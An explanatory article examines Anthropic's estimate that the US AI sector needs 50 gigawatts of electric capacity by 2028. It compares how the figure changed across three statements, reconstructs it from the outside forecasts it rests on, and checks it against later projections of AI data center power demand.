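# Anthropic's estimate that US AI needs 50 gigawatts of power by 2028

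## What exactly did Anthropic say, and what does 50 gigawatts mean?

In a report dated July 21, 2025, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, estimated that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The report, *Build AI in America*, was written for federal policymakers and covers how the country could build data centers, power plants and transmission lines faster. Anthropic had given the White House a similar number in March 2025, and it used the number again in February 2026. All three statements mention 50 gigawatts, but they do not make the same claim.

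### Capacity, energy and the parts of a data center

The 50-gigawatt (GW) figure is a capacity, the most power that a data center can draw, or that a power plant can supply, at any one moment. Energy is the amount of electricity used over time, and a whole country's use is conveniently measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh. Annual statistics on electricity use measure energy. Grid operators, which balance supply and demand across a region, must also plan for capacity because they have to meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year. Their forecasts of future demand, called load forecasts, therefore usually give the yearly peak in gigawatts.

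Critical IT power is the power capacity available to a data center's servers and networking equipment. It excludes cooling and power lost in the building's electrical systems. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data center's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. Utilization is a site's average power draw as a share of its capacity.

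Suppose a data center has 1 GW of critical IT power and a PUE of 1.25. The whole site then needs 1.25 GW of capacity, so people can correctly call it either a 1 GW or a 1.25 GW data center. At 80 percent utilization, the site draws 1 GW on average and uses 8.76 TWh a year.

The 50 GW figure has the same ambiguity, because Anthropic never specifies whether it means critical IT power or the power of whole facilities. The company was aware of the distinction, since it notes that one of the forecasts it cites, by the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, excludes cooling and other building systems. At a PUE of 1.25, 50 GW of critical IT power would require 62.5 GW at the sites, whereas 50 GW at the sites would leave 40 GW for computing. The phrase "electric capacity", in a report about power plants and transmission lines, fits the whole-facility reading better but is not conclusive.

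Fifty gigawatts is a little under 4 percent of US generating capacity, which is roughly 1,300 GW. If the figure covers whole facilities and they run at 80 percent utilization, they would use about 350 TWh a year, or around 8 percent of the roughly 4,300 TWh the country generates. The second percentage is higher because American power plants together produce well under half of what their capacity would allow, while the data centers in this example run at 80 percent of theirs.

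Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Advocates for U.S. AI Infrastructure Development* attributes to Anthropic the claim that 50 GW is double New York City's peak demand. The comparison appears to be wrong, since the city's demand peaks at around 11 GW, making 50 GW between four and five times as much. California is a better comparison. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), a study of Anthropic's own electricity use, equates 9.6 GW with 18 percent of California's peak demand. That implies a statewide peak of about 53 GW, close to Anthropic's estimate for AI.

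AI companies use this power for training, the computation that produces a model, and for inference, which is running a finished model for users. A single inference task takes far less computing than a training run, but the total grows with use. When Anthropic wrote its report, developers trained the largest models mainly within single data centers, where they could link the chips closely together, so training needed a lot of power at a few sites. Inference can run at many smaller sites, preferably near customers, because distance adds delay. Having 50 GW nationally therefore doesn't guarantee that any one site can power a training run. In July 2025 Anthropic expected a training run in 2028 to use a 5 GW data center, while the largest nuclear plants in the country produce only about 4 to 4.5 GW.

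### Three statements, three meanings

The earliest version of the estimate appears in Anthropic's March 6, 2025 submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting proposals for a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, would require linked computing clusters drawing about 5 GW. Several developers would each need that much, so the company expected that the country would have to add tens of gigawatts within three years, plus substantial power for inference. It suggested that the government adopt a national target of 50 "additional gigawatts" for AI, to be built by 2027. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, also read this as 50 GW on top of existing capacity.

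The March number was a goal that Anthropic wanted the government to adopt. It was for new supply, which would have to be built in less than three years, even if "by 2027" means by the end of that year.

In July, Anthropic wrote that the US AI sector was "on track to require at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028". Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that the country must be prepared to operate that much capacity for AI workloads. The word "operate" makes it fairly clear that the 50 GW is a total, including the AI data centers already running in 2025. The July estimate is therefore smaller than the March target by whatever capacity the sector already had, and it allows one more year.

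Anthropic also now expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027, 60 percent less than the 5 GW it had projected four and a half months earlier, in March. It pushed the 5 GW data center back to 2028. Unlike the March projection, the July one applied only if the United States "unlocks its energy sector's potential".

There is some tension in the July wording. "On track to require" sounds like a forecast, but the list of key facts at the front of the report gives the 50 GW as what the country needs "to sustain its AI leadership", which is a requirement for a goal. A few pages later, Anthropic states that America is *not* on track to meet AI's energy needs by 2028. These statements are consistent only if the 50 GW is what AI companies would want to use, or what the country would need to stay ahead, rather than what will be built. This affects how to test the estimate.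 If the United States ends 2028 with 35 GW of AI capacity, a forecast of construction will have failed, but a claim about need will not clearly have failed, since its defenders can reply that the shortage held American AI back.

The third statement is the least specific. Anthropic published a pledge on electricity prices on February 11, 2026 (date confirmed by SiliconANGLE, 2026). Its opening lines say the American AI sector will need 50 GW or more "over the next several years". They don't mention 2028 or specify whether the 50 GW is new or total. The pledge's only statement about training is that a single frontier model would soon require "gigawatts of power".

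| | March 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 50 GW | At least 50 GW | At least 50 GW |
| New or total | New | Total | Not specified |
| Deadline | By 2027 | By 2028 | "Over the next several years" |
| Kind of statement | Target for government | Forecast mixed with a statement of need | Statement of need |
| One frontier training run | About 5 GW by 2027 | 2 GW in 2027, 5 GW in 2028 | "Gigawatts", soon |

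Anthropic's February sentence gives no year, so it does not by itself support the claim of 50 GW *by 2028*. The missing year doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic changed its estimate. A promise about household bills does not need a precise date for national demand, and Anthropic did not withdraw the earlier date. The February version appears to be the latest as of December 2026, although Anthropic has since published other material on infrastructure, and a newer figure may be in a regulatory filing or on its policy pages.

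"By 2028" could mean by the start of the year or any time within it. The appendix to the July report gives early 2028 as the target for finishing construction of the training data centers. Anthropic describes the appendix's dates as targets, not forecasts, but they suggest that it meant early in the year.

### What the number was for

In *Build AI in America*, Anthropic used the estimate to argue that the United States could not build enough capacity by 2028 under its existing rules. A frontier data center may take 18 to 24 months to build, and developers must generally have their land-use and environmental permits, and any approvals for new transmission lines, before construction can begin. To finish by 2028, they therefore needed those approvals by 2026. Yet many of the approval processes take two years or more on average, and new transmission projects since 2005 have taken more than ten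 years to complete.

Interconnection, the approval and equipment that join a power plant or a large customer to the grid, is a partial exception because construction can start without it. But new power plants typically waited four to six years for it, and a data center cannot run at full capacity until it has its power. Developers can avoid some of the delay with behind-the-meter power, which is generated at the customer's site and does not pass through the public grid. Anthropic doubted that this could fully solve the problem for the largest sites, because it would be hard to build 5 GW of generation next to a single data center by 2028.

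For training, Anthropic proposed that the Departments of Defense and Energy lease out federal land for data centers. Building on federal land avoids state and local zoning but brings in the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they approve a project. Anthropic considered this a good trade because the federal government can speed up its own reviews, for example with a "programmatic" review that examines the general effects of data centers before anyone has picked a site. For transmission, the Department of Energy could use existing legal powers to partner with private developers and approve lines in place of state regulators. For interconnection, Anthropic aimed to cut the wait to two or three years, mostly through changes by utilities, such as faster connection for customers who agree to use less power on days of peak demand.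 As a last resort, the President could compel connections under the Defense Production Act.

A second group of proposals dealt with inference and the wider economy. It included faster permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear plants, loan guarantees for makers of transformers and circuit breakers, and support for training electricians.

The schedule was tight even under its own assumptions. A developer who got the last permit in December 2026 and then built for 18 to 24 months would finish between June and December 2028, in time to count toward a total for the end of that year but not the beginning.

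Anthropic also made a comparison with China, where construction permits typically take three to six months. China brought more than 400 GW of new generating capacity online in 2024, and the United States added about a tenth as much, excluding storage. Anthropic did not break the Chinese figure down by source, but official Chinese statistics show about 277 GW of solar and 80 GW of wind, together more than 80 percent of the total. Solar and wind farms produce much less over a year than their capacity suggests. At typical Chinese output, those 357 GW yield about as much energy as 60 GW running continuously, so China's additions produce far less electricity than 400 nuclear reactors would. The ten-to-one ratio may still hold after this correction, because solar made up most of the American additions too. The 400 GW also serves the whole Chinese economy, whereas the 50 GW is for AI alone.

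The White House published its AI Action Plan later in July 2025. Anthropic welcomed the plan's permitting sections as consistent with its own March submission, and repeated the submission's warning that American developers might have to move operations overseas if they could not get enough power at home.

By February 2026, Anthropic was using the figure to discuss who would pay for the buildout. It promised to cover the price increases that its data centers cause for other consumers. It would pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers require and work to bring new power generation online to match their needs. Where that generation was not yet running, it would estimate and cover the data centers' effect on local prices. It said it was investing in systems that cut its data centers' consumption at peak times. The promise was firm only for data centers that partners develop for Anthropic's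 own workloads. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, the company was still "exploring further ways" to address the effects.

*Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (Plautz, 2026) noted that the White House had been discussing a similar pledge with large technology companies. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) describes an early example of such an arrangement. Under an August 2026 deal, the investors Macquarie and GIC will own and fund a set of new US data centers, while Anthropic pays rent and covers the local electricity bill.

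Anthropic stands to gain from most of the policies it proposed. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion investment in data centers in Texas and New York. By October 2026 it had contracted for 15 GW of computing capacity, according to a report in The Information that Better Data Center Project cites. Faster permits and connections would make those projects cheaper and less risky, and a large national figure makes the case for them seem more urgent. But between March and July 2025 Anthropic cut its 2027 projection for a training run from 5 GW to 2 GW, which it had little reason to do if it wanted only the most alarming number. Its commercial interest is a reason to check the 50 GW estimate closely, but whether the estimate is sound depends on the outside forecasts Anthropic used and how it derived a US figure from them.

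## How was the figure reached, and does the reasoning hold?

Anthropic supported the 50 GW estimate in two ways. It collected outside forecasts of AI's power demand and estimated the US share. It also added up the power that American developers would need for training and included an allowance for inference. *Build AI in America* presents both arguments in three pages but doesn't show the full calculation. A reader can reconstruct most of it from the figures cited, but has to guess at a few of the choices.

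### The outside forecasts in one unit

Anthropic begins with a 2023 forecast by Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, that AI data centers would need 14 to 19 GW worldwide by 2028. It then gives three newer and much higher forecasts, from SemiAnalysis, the RAND Corporation and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL). Only RAND's forecast dates from 2025, though Anthropic introduces all three as "examples from this year". SemiAnalysis published in March 2024 and LBNL in December 2024.

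RAND's January 2025 forecast for 2028 is six to eight times Schneider Electric's, which came out at most two years earlier. Later forecasters had seen more of the surge in AI chip sales, so their numbers deserve more weight. But forecasts for the same year that change this much within two years shouldn't be expected to be precise enough to separate 50 GW from 40 or 60.

Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, built the SemiAnalysis forecast from a model of chip shipments and data on more than 3,500 North American data centers, including sites under construction. For the shipment model, they forecast how many units of each type of AI chip manufacturers will ship, multiply by the power each chip and its supporting equipment need, and add up the results. Their worked example is a cluster of 20,480 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 has a design power of 700 watts, but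 its share of the surrounding processors, memory, networking and storage brings the total to 1,389 watts, so the cluster needs 28.4 megawatts of critical IT power.

Patel and colleagues used the chip model to project that AI would need about 40 GW of critical IT power worldwide by 2026. Their 2028 figures are behind the article's paywall, but Anthropic gives them as roughly 80 GW worldwide, including 56 GW in the United States. At a PUE of 1.25, the value in the worked example, facilities with 56 GW of critical IT power need 70 GW in total.

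RAND, a nonprofit research institute, forecast AI's power needs by extrapolating the growth of AI chip production. Its newsletter item *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) gives a worldwide total of 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. The 117 GW that Anthropic cites for 2028 is consistent with that growth, which is about 70 percent a year. RAND's figures are for the total power capacity of AI data centers, so the 117 GW appears to need no adjustment for cooling. If the United States has 45 percent of the 117 GW, its share is about 53 GW.

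That result depends heavily on the growth rate. RAND started from about 21 GW in 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. To reach 117 GW, that figure has to grow 77 percent a year for three years. At 50 percent a year, which would still be extraordinary for an industry of this size, the world would reach 71 GW in 2028 and the United States would reach 32 GW.

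LBNL, a Department of Energy laboratory, made its forecast at the request of Congress. In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) used shipments and typical lifetimes to estimate how many servers, storage drives and network switches are in use each year. They multiplied these numbers by the average power of each type of equipment, then added cooling and other overhead. They forecast that all American data centers, including those not used for AI, would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028.

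Dividing this by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of 37 to 66 GW. Shehabi and colleagues then assumed that data centers use 50 percent of their capacity on average, which doubles the range to 74 to 132 GW of capacity. Anthropic writes that data centers "will operate using" 74 to 132 GW, which blurs the difference between capacity and average draw.

Shehabi and colleagues do not derive the 50 percent figure, but it fits the rest of their model. They assume that a training server is busy 80 percent of the time, drawing 70 percent of its rated power, and otherwise idles at 20 percent. It therefore averages 60 percent of its rating over the year. An inference server, busy 40 percent of the time, averages 40 percent. Patel and colleagues use 80 percent in their example for essentially the same machine, an eight-chip H100 server that both groups rate at about 10.2 kilowatts. In the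 measurements behind the LBNL model, such servers averaged 7.9 kilowatts during intensive training, or about 78 percent of their rating. They would therefore have to train almost without a break to average 80 percent over a year. Operators can raise the building's utilization, though, by installing more servers than it could power if all of them ran at their full rating.

The other adjustment removes computing that isn't AI. Shehabi and colleagues expect all servers together to use 240 to 380 TWh in 2028. Conventional servers used almost 60 TWh in 2023, so if that stays flat, AI servers will use about 180 to 320 TWh. The top of this range is close to MIT Technology Review's figure of 326 TWh for AI in 2028, as quoted by Energy Central, an energy industry website. Shehabi and colleagues also project a national PUE of 1.15 to 1.35. Including that overhead brings AI's total to roughly 207 to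 432 TWh, or 24 to 49 GW on average.

| Utilization | All US data centers, 2028 | AI only, rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 74–132 GW | 47–99 GW |
| 60 percent | 62–110 GW | 39–82 GW |
| 80 percent | 46–83 GW | 30–62 GW |

Anthropic was right that AI makes up most of LBNL's total, since the rough estimate puts its share at about two-thirds to three-quarters. But the range Anthropic printed makes 50 GW look like a very cautious reading of LBNL. If only AI is counted, 50 GW is near the bottom of the range at 50 percent utilization and above the middle at 80 percent.

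### From a world total to an American requirement

To get from world demand to American demand, Anthropic noted that the United States accounts for "almost half" of the electricity that data centers use worldwide, based on the International Energy Agency's figure of about 45 percent. It then arrived at its minimum by arguing that the country must keep pace with global AI growth to remain at the frontier.

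The 45 percent covers data centers of every kind, and the American share of AI computing is probably larger. In SemiAnalysis's forecast it is 70 percent, or 56 GW out of 80. The choice of share matters as much as the choice of forecast. Using 45 percent of SemiAnalysis's world total gives 36 GW of critical IT power, or 45 GW for whole facilities, which is less than Anthropic's minimum. Using 70 percent of RAND's total gives 82 GW. Anthropic does not explain how it chose between these shares and forecasts. It most likely rounded down, either from the 53 GW that is 45 percent of RAND's total, or from SemiAnalysis's American estimate of 56 GW without adding power for cooling.

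The step from "keep pace" to "must" is a policy judgment. SemiAnalysis's 56 GW is a forecast of what American companies will build, so it needs no assumption about leadership. Multiplying a world total by today's American share instead gives the capacity needed to keep that share from shrinking. The country could lose some of its share and still have the best models, because training them takes only part of the capacity.

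One of Anthropic's own sources discusses this option. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta argued for a large American buildout in *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States* (2024), a paper for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. They expected that most new AI capacity would have to go abroad if American power generation grew no faster than forecast. In that case, they suggested, policymakers might reserve scarce American power for training and let more inference happen elsewhere. Anthropic could reply that inference works better near users, many of whom are American. Better service and economic benefits are good reasons to want that capacity at home, but staying at the frontier of model development doesn't depend on local inference in the same way.

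The argument is also partly circular. Patel and colleagues found from satellite images that companies were putting most of their AI clusters in the United States, so much of "global AI growth" is American growth. If American projects fell behind schedule and nobody replaced them abroad, the world total would fall too, and the country would need less than 50 GW to keep pace with it.

### How independent are the forecasts?

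The three high forecasts, from RAND, SemiAnalysis and LBNL, lend each other only limited support because all of them rely on figures for AI chip output or shipments. RAND extrapolated these figures, SemiAnalysis modeled them chip by chip, and LBNL bought forecasts of them from the market research firm IDC. If chip sales grow more slowly than expected, all three forecasts will be too high.

LBNL's range of 325 to 580 TWh shows how much the forecast of chip shipments can matter. Shehabi and colleagues used IDC's 2024 forecast for the upper end. For the lower end they used IDC's forecast from the year before, assuming that the jump in AI activity in late 2024 would not last. Much of the gap comes from the difference between the two forecasts, along with different assumptions about how hard the servers work and how efficiently operators cool them.

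Counting chips still has advantages. Manufacturers sell many of them under contract in advance, so shipments are fairly predictable a year or two ahead. Counting chips also avoids relying on announced data centers, which a developer may propose to a utility and then build elsewhere or not at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that chip production limits are unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, provided that investment continues.

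A chip forecast gives the power the chips would use if they all had somewhere to run. Patel and colleagues described their demand figures as coming "purely from chip demand" and warned that construction would not go so smoothly. The method suits an estimate of what AI companies will want, which is one reading of Anthropic's "require", but it is much weaker evidence about how much capacity will be running in 2028.

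Long extrapolations from equipment data have also been both too high and too low. In 2016, LBNL assumed that the power of the largest servers would keep rising by 7 percent a year, reaching 20 kilowatts by 2020. Shehabi and colleagues now use 10 kilowatts. The 2016 study also did not account for the growth of AI, and its main scenario had total data center electricity use staying flat to 2020. By the newer estimate, actual use from 2018 onward was higher than in any of the 2016 scenarios.

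Estimates based on chip production can still differ widely. IFP's Fist and Datta, who also used this method, estimated that AI data centers worldwide could grow from about 10 GW in 2024 to somewhat more than 140 GW in 2030, less than half of RAND's 327 GW for that year. They compared several estimates and thought the differences came mainly from assumptions about how many future chips would be high-power models.

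### Adding up training and inference

Anthropic's other calculation starts with the 5 GW training run it expected in 2028. It said a "handful" of American companies would each need that much and put the total for frontier training at 20 to 25 GW, which implies four or five companies. It added that many people expect inference to use as much computing and energy as training, or more. If inference needs the same capacity, the total is 40 to 50 GW, and only the top of that range reaches Anthropic's figure.

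For the claim about inference, Anthropic cites LBNL and IFP, and both sources give a roughly even split between training and inference. Shehabi and colleagues at LBNL put training at 50 to 53 percent of AI servers' energy use in 2028. Fist and Datta at IFP argue that letting either side dominate would be wasteful, because a developer can use more computing in training to get a model that needs less per use, or the reverse. They add that inference took about 60 percent of Google's AI computing from 2019 to 2021.

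If training and inference use equal amounts of energy, however, inference needs more capacity. Under LBNL's assumptions, inference servers average 40 percent of their rated power and training servers 60 percent, so inference needs 1.5 times as much capacity to use the same energy. With 20 to 25 GW for training, inference would need 30 to 38 GW, for a total of 50 to 63 GW. This calculation supports Anthropic's estimate better than the company's own wording suggests.

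The whole calculation depends on the 5 GW training run, and the evidence for one by 2028 is weak. Anthropic wrote that developers and other experts expected it "by 2028-2030", then used the earliest year in its calculation. IFP, which Anthropic cites for the claim, expected clusters of about 5 GW by 2030, possibly spread over several sites. IFP's only support for 2028 is a reported plan by Microsoft and OpenAI for a supercomputer that would use "as much as" 5 GW.

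Other forecasts for 2028 were much lower than Anthropic's 5 GW. RAND expected a training run to need up to 1 GW at a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, and the forecasting group Epoch AI estimated 1 to 2 GW for 2028, as S&P Global reported. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) calls a 2 GW system in 2028 likely feasible. It projects that the leading system's power will double every year to reach 9 GW in 2030, or about 4.5 GW in 2029. Anthropic's figure therefore looks one or two years early.

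Replacing the 5 GW with these lower figures changes the result completely:

| Power per training run | Training, four or five developers | Total if inference needs the same | Inference needed to reach 50 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 20–25 GW | 40–50 GW | 25–30 GW |
| 2 GW | 8–10 GW | 16–20 GW | 40–42 GW |
| 1 GW | 4–5 GW | 8–10 GW | 45–46 GW |

For the total to reach 50 GW, inference would have to use at least four times as much capacity as training if each training run used 2 GW, and at least nine times as much if each used 1 GW.

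Anthropic has evidence that outside forecasters lack because it knows its own plans, which may include a break with the historical trend. But it reached the estimate by multiplying one company's plan by four or five. It presumably knew far less about its competitors' intentions, and even its own plan had just slipped by a year.

The 50 GW total could still be right even if the largest training run is smaller than 5 GW, because developers also use their computers to run experiments, train smaller models and prepare the next large one, often at the same time. RAND forecasts a run of up to 1 GW in 2028 and a world total of 117 GW, so the largest run would use less than 1 percent of all AI capacity. But without a 5 GW run, counting one giant run per company no longer produces the 50 GW total. This second calculation then gives the first hardly any support, and the estimate depends on the outside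 forecasts and the American share.

### Is 50 gigawatts a minimum?

Anthropic qualified its estimate enough to answer the objection that 50 GW is too exact. It wrote "at least", acknowledged that experts disagree about the exact estimates, and made its policy argument conditional on the numbers being "approximately right". Its case for faster permits also doesn't depend on the exact number, since 40 GW would also be hard to connect by 2028 under the rules it described.

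But "at least 50" is a stronger claim than "about 50". A minimum should hold even when the assumptions are somewhat unfavorable, and this one often doesn't. It fails if the American share of SemiAnalysis's world total is 45 percent, or if RAND's growth rate is 50 percent instead of 77. The low end of LBNL's range for AI alone is below 50 GW, even at the utilization LBNL chose. The best support for a minimum is SemiAnalysis's direct estimate for the United States, which is 70 GW with cooling, 20 GW above the minimum. That estimate was 16 months old when Anthropic published its report.

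## What do later forecasts of AI demand say about 2028?

The closest outside check on Anthropic's figure is EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), published with Epoch AI a month after *Build AI in America*. It covers only the AI part of the data center industry and counts whole facilities, including cooling. EPRI and Epoch AI estimate US AI capacity at about 5 GW in 2025 and more than 50 GW by 2030, two years after Anthropic's date. Most forecasts published since that paper are higher.

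### Growing from 5 gigawatts

The 5 GW is half of a rough world total, which EPRI and Epoch AI estimated in two ways. The first used the electricity consumption of data centers worldwide, which was about 415 TWh in 2024. Around 15 percent of that went to AI, which is an average of 7 GW, or about 10 GW of capacity at 70 percent utilization. The second used the world's stock of Nvidia and Google AI chips, which by mid-2024 was equivalent to about 4 million H100s. At 1,500 watts each, those need 6 GW, and growth since then would have raised that to about 9 GW. EPRI and Epoch AI settled on 10 GW and assumed that half of it was in the United States, but noted that the exact share is unknown.

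They then extended the total to 2030 along four paths. One continues the recent growth in the power needs of installed Nvidia chips, which was 64 percent a year. The chips' total computing power was growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, while the work chips did per watt was growing by a factor of about 1.4. Another path uses an estimate that AI chip production could grow by up to 70 percent a year, the rate RAND also used.

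The remaining paths are based on spending. Large cloud companies planned to invest up to $371 billion in AI data centers in 2025, enough for roughly 10 GW of new capacity. EPRI and Epoch AI expected each dollar to keep paying for about the same amount of capacity, because chip performance per watt and per dollar improve at similar rates. They considered one case in which spending keeps growing 40 percent a year and another in which it grows 5 percent, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast.

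Applying the same growth rates to 2028 gives the last column:

| Basis of the path | Growth per year | US AI capacity by 2030 | US AI capacity by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia chips | 64 percent | 60 GW | 22 GW |
| Chip production | 70 percent | 70 GW | 25 GW |
| Spending, at its 2025 growth rate | 40 percent | 50 GW | Up to 27 GW |
| Spending, Bloomberg Intelligence forecast | 5 percent | 30 GW | 21 GW |

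The paths are still close together in 2028, though they are far apart by 2030. On the spending paths, the percentage applies to each year's additions, so even the slowest one adds about 10 GW a year worldwide from the start. Capacity would have to multiply by about 2.15 every year to go from 5 GW to 50 GW in three years, and none of the paths grows nearly that fast.

Two choices in this calculation could be unfair to Anthropic. One is the American share. EPRI and Epoch AI also mention a higher figure, 75 percent, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found among large AI clusters. That dataset relies on public information and may miss many clusters, especially in China. At 75 percent, the 64 and 70 percent paths give 33 to 37 GW in 2028.

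The result also depends on the date. The 10 GW world total fits the beginning of 2025 best, so three years of growth lead only to the beginning of 2028. A fourth year, to the end of 2028, gives 36 to 42 GW if the US has half the world's capacity, and 54 to 63 GW if it has three-quarters. On these numbers, the US reaches Anthropic's 50 GW only if it has the larger share and "by 2028" means by the end of that year.

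### The size of one training run

Most of the paper is about the power needed for a single training run, which was also the starting point for Anthropic's second calculation. The computation used to train the largest models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. Power has grown more slowly, because chips do more work per watt and because developers train for longer, so a smaller cluster can do the same work. Growth in power is therefore growth in computation divided by growth in both efficiency and duration.

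EPRI and Epoch AI expected efficiency to improve by 33 to 52 percent a year, with the higher figure allowing for a switch to less precise arithmetic. They expected training runs to lengthen by 10 to 20 percent a year. With middle values, power would grow about 2.6 times a year, from 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15). EPRI and Epoch AI also drew values at random from each factor's range and got 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. Starting from 80 to 100 megawatts in early 2025, power would reach 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

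The middle value is higher than the historical 2.2 because EPRI and Epoch AI think developers can't keep lengthening their training runs at the old rate. Many runs already last about 100 days, and one longer than 14 or 15 months would do worse than one started later on better chips. This is probably the weakest step in the forecast, because a developer who can't train for longer might settle for less computation instead of building a bigger cluster. EPRI and Epoch AI acknowledge this and show the unadjusted historical trend alongside their forecast.

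They also listed Anthropic's March 2025 prediction of a 5 GW training run by 2027 among the industry's plans, and said it "would be much faster than the historical trend". The largest run at the time by power use, from Elon Musk's xAI, drew about 150 megawatts. Reaching 5 GW two years later would take growth of almost 6 times a year. Reaching it in 2028, as Anthropic predicted in July, would take growth of 3.2 times a year if the cluster is ready at the start of the year and 2.4 times if it is ready at the end. The July date is therefore defensible if it means the end of 2028, although Anthropic's own construction targets were for early 2028.

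Construction so far supports the lower forecast. As of September 2026, the largest AI data center was xAI's Colossus 2, with about 950 megawatts of critical IT power. Epoch AI found that the power of the largest site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3 times a year). It expects the largest site by mid-2028 to be a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, at about 2.3 GW. A 5 GW training run in 2028 would have to link several sites, as Google has already done on a smaller scale.

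Such runs take part of a developer's computing. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) reports that the final training run took less than a quarter of research and development computing at each of three AI developers Epoch AI studied.

### A higher starting point

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI chips worldwide needed about 30 GW at the end of 2025. If the 2025 paper's figure of 10 GW had grown by 64 to 70 percent, it would have reached only 16 or 17 GW by then.

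Differences in method explain part of the gap. Epoch AI multiplied the rated power of every chip sold by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. That gives 1,750 watts for an H100, compared with 1,500 in the joint paper. If the ratio is similar for other chips, this difference explains about 4 GW of the 30. The new estimate also includes chips that companies had bought but not yet plugged in, which matters when sales are growing this fast. But even a figure of 20 or 25 GW would mean that the joint paper started too low or underestimated growth in 2025.

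The new starting point greatly reduces the growth that Anthropic's figure requires:

| US AI capacity at the start | Growth per year to reach 50 GW at the start of 2028 | Growth per year to reach 50 GW at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GW in early 2025 (half the world total) | 115 percent | 78 percent |
| 7.5 GW in early 2025 (three-quarters) | 88 percent | 61 percent |
| 15 GW at the end of 2025 (half) | 83 percent | 49 percent |
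| 22.5 GW at the end of 2025 (three-quarters) | 49 percent | 31 percent |

If the world's capacity keeps growing 64 to 70 percent a year from the end of 2025, the United States will pass 50 GW during 2028 if it has half of that capacity, or during 2027 if it has three-quarters. Bloomberg Intelligence's 5 percent path is already out of date. Spending gives some reason to expect fast growth. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and are set to invest 75 percent more in 2026.

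Forecasters don't expect growth of 64 to 70 percent to last through the decade, though. Ostrovsky writes that US AI data centers could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues, about twice the figure in the joint paper from a year earlier. Capacity starting at 15 to 22.5 GW would have to grow only 35 to 46 percent a year to reach 100 GW at the end of 2030. At that pace, it would be 32 to 41 GW at the start of 2028 and 47 to 55 GW at the end of that year.

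The IEA is more cautious, expecting the electricity use of AI-focused data centers worldwide to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25 percent a year. If American capacity grew at that rate from the same starting point, it would reach 29 to 44 GW by the end of 2028. Of the newer forecasts, this is the clearest evidence against Anthropic's estimate of 50 GW.

### Forecasts for the whole industry

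The other new forecasts cover all data centers, so estimating AI demand from them takes more guesswork. They are useful partly because some of them avoid the shared weakness of the forecasts that Anthropic cited, which is their dependence on chip sales.

Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Intelligence 2026*, produced EPRI's new scenarios from state-level data on operating, unfinished and planned data centers. They expect data centers to use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent, and their projections are about 60 percent higher than EPRI's from 2024. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) sets out how much construction each scenario requires:

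- **Low, 9 percent:** most projects under construction and 25 percent of those in advanced planning are operating by 2030.
- **Medium, 13 percent:** all projects under construction are operating, with 75 percent of those in advanced planning and 10 percent of those in early planning.
- **High, 17 percent:** all projects under construction or in advanced planning are operating, with 30 percent of those in early planning.

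These scenarios roughly match LBNL's 2024 forecast through 2028, though they are based on counts of projects and LBNL's is based on counts of equipment. Because the methods differ, this agreement is better evidence than agreement between two chip-based forecasts would be.

*Powering Intelligence*, a brief by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues on the same study, forecasts 56 to 132 GW of IT capacity by 2030, up from 35 to 44 GW in 2024. At a constant annual growth rate, the total would be 48 to 92 GW in 2028. AI now accounts for 15 to 25 percent of data center electricity, so other computing, including cryptocurrency mining, may take about 28 to 35 GW. If that stays flat, about 20 to 56 GW would be left for AI in 2028, not counting power for cooling. Anthropic's estimate of 50 GW is near the top of this range.

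LBNL updated its forecast in June 2026. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centers will use 464 TWh in 2028, close to the middle of the laboratory's earlier range. It gives no new range for 2028, but for 2030 it projects 649 TWh, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

The total is stable even though some of the figures behind it have changed a lot. IDC has cut its forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, but the chips have become more powerful. Smith and colleagues also now assume that inference servers will run at about 20 percent of their computing capability in 2030, instead of the 40 percent used in the 2024 report. Industry experts told them that operators must install enough servers for the busiest hours, and that many sit nearly idle the rest of the time.

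This change lowers the electricity forecast but not the capacity that data centers need. Smith and colleagues make the same point with a scenario in which inference servers are busier and use more power when idle, which raises electricity use in 2030 to 782 TWh without changing the amount of equipment.

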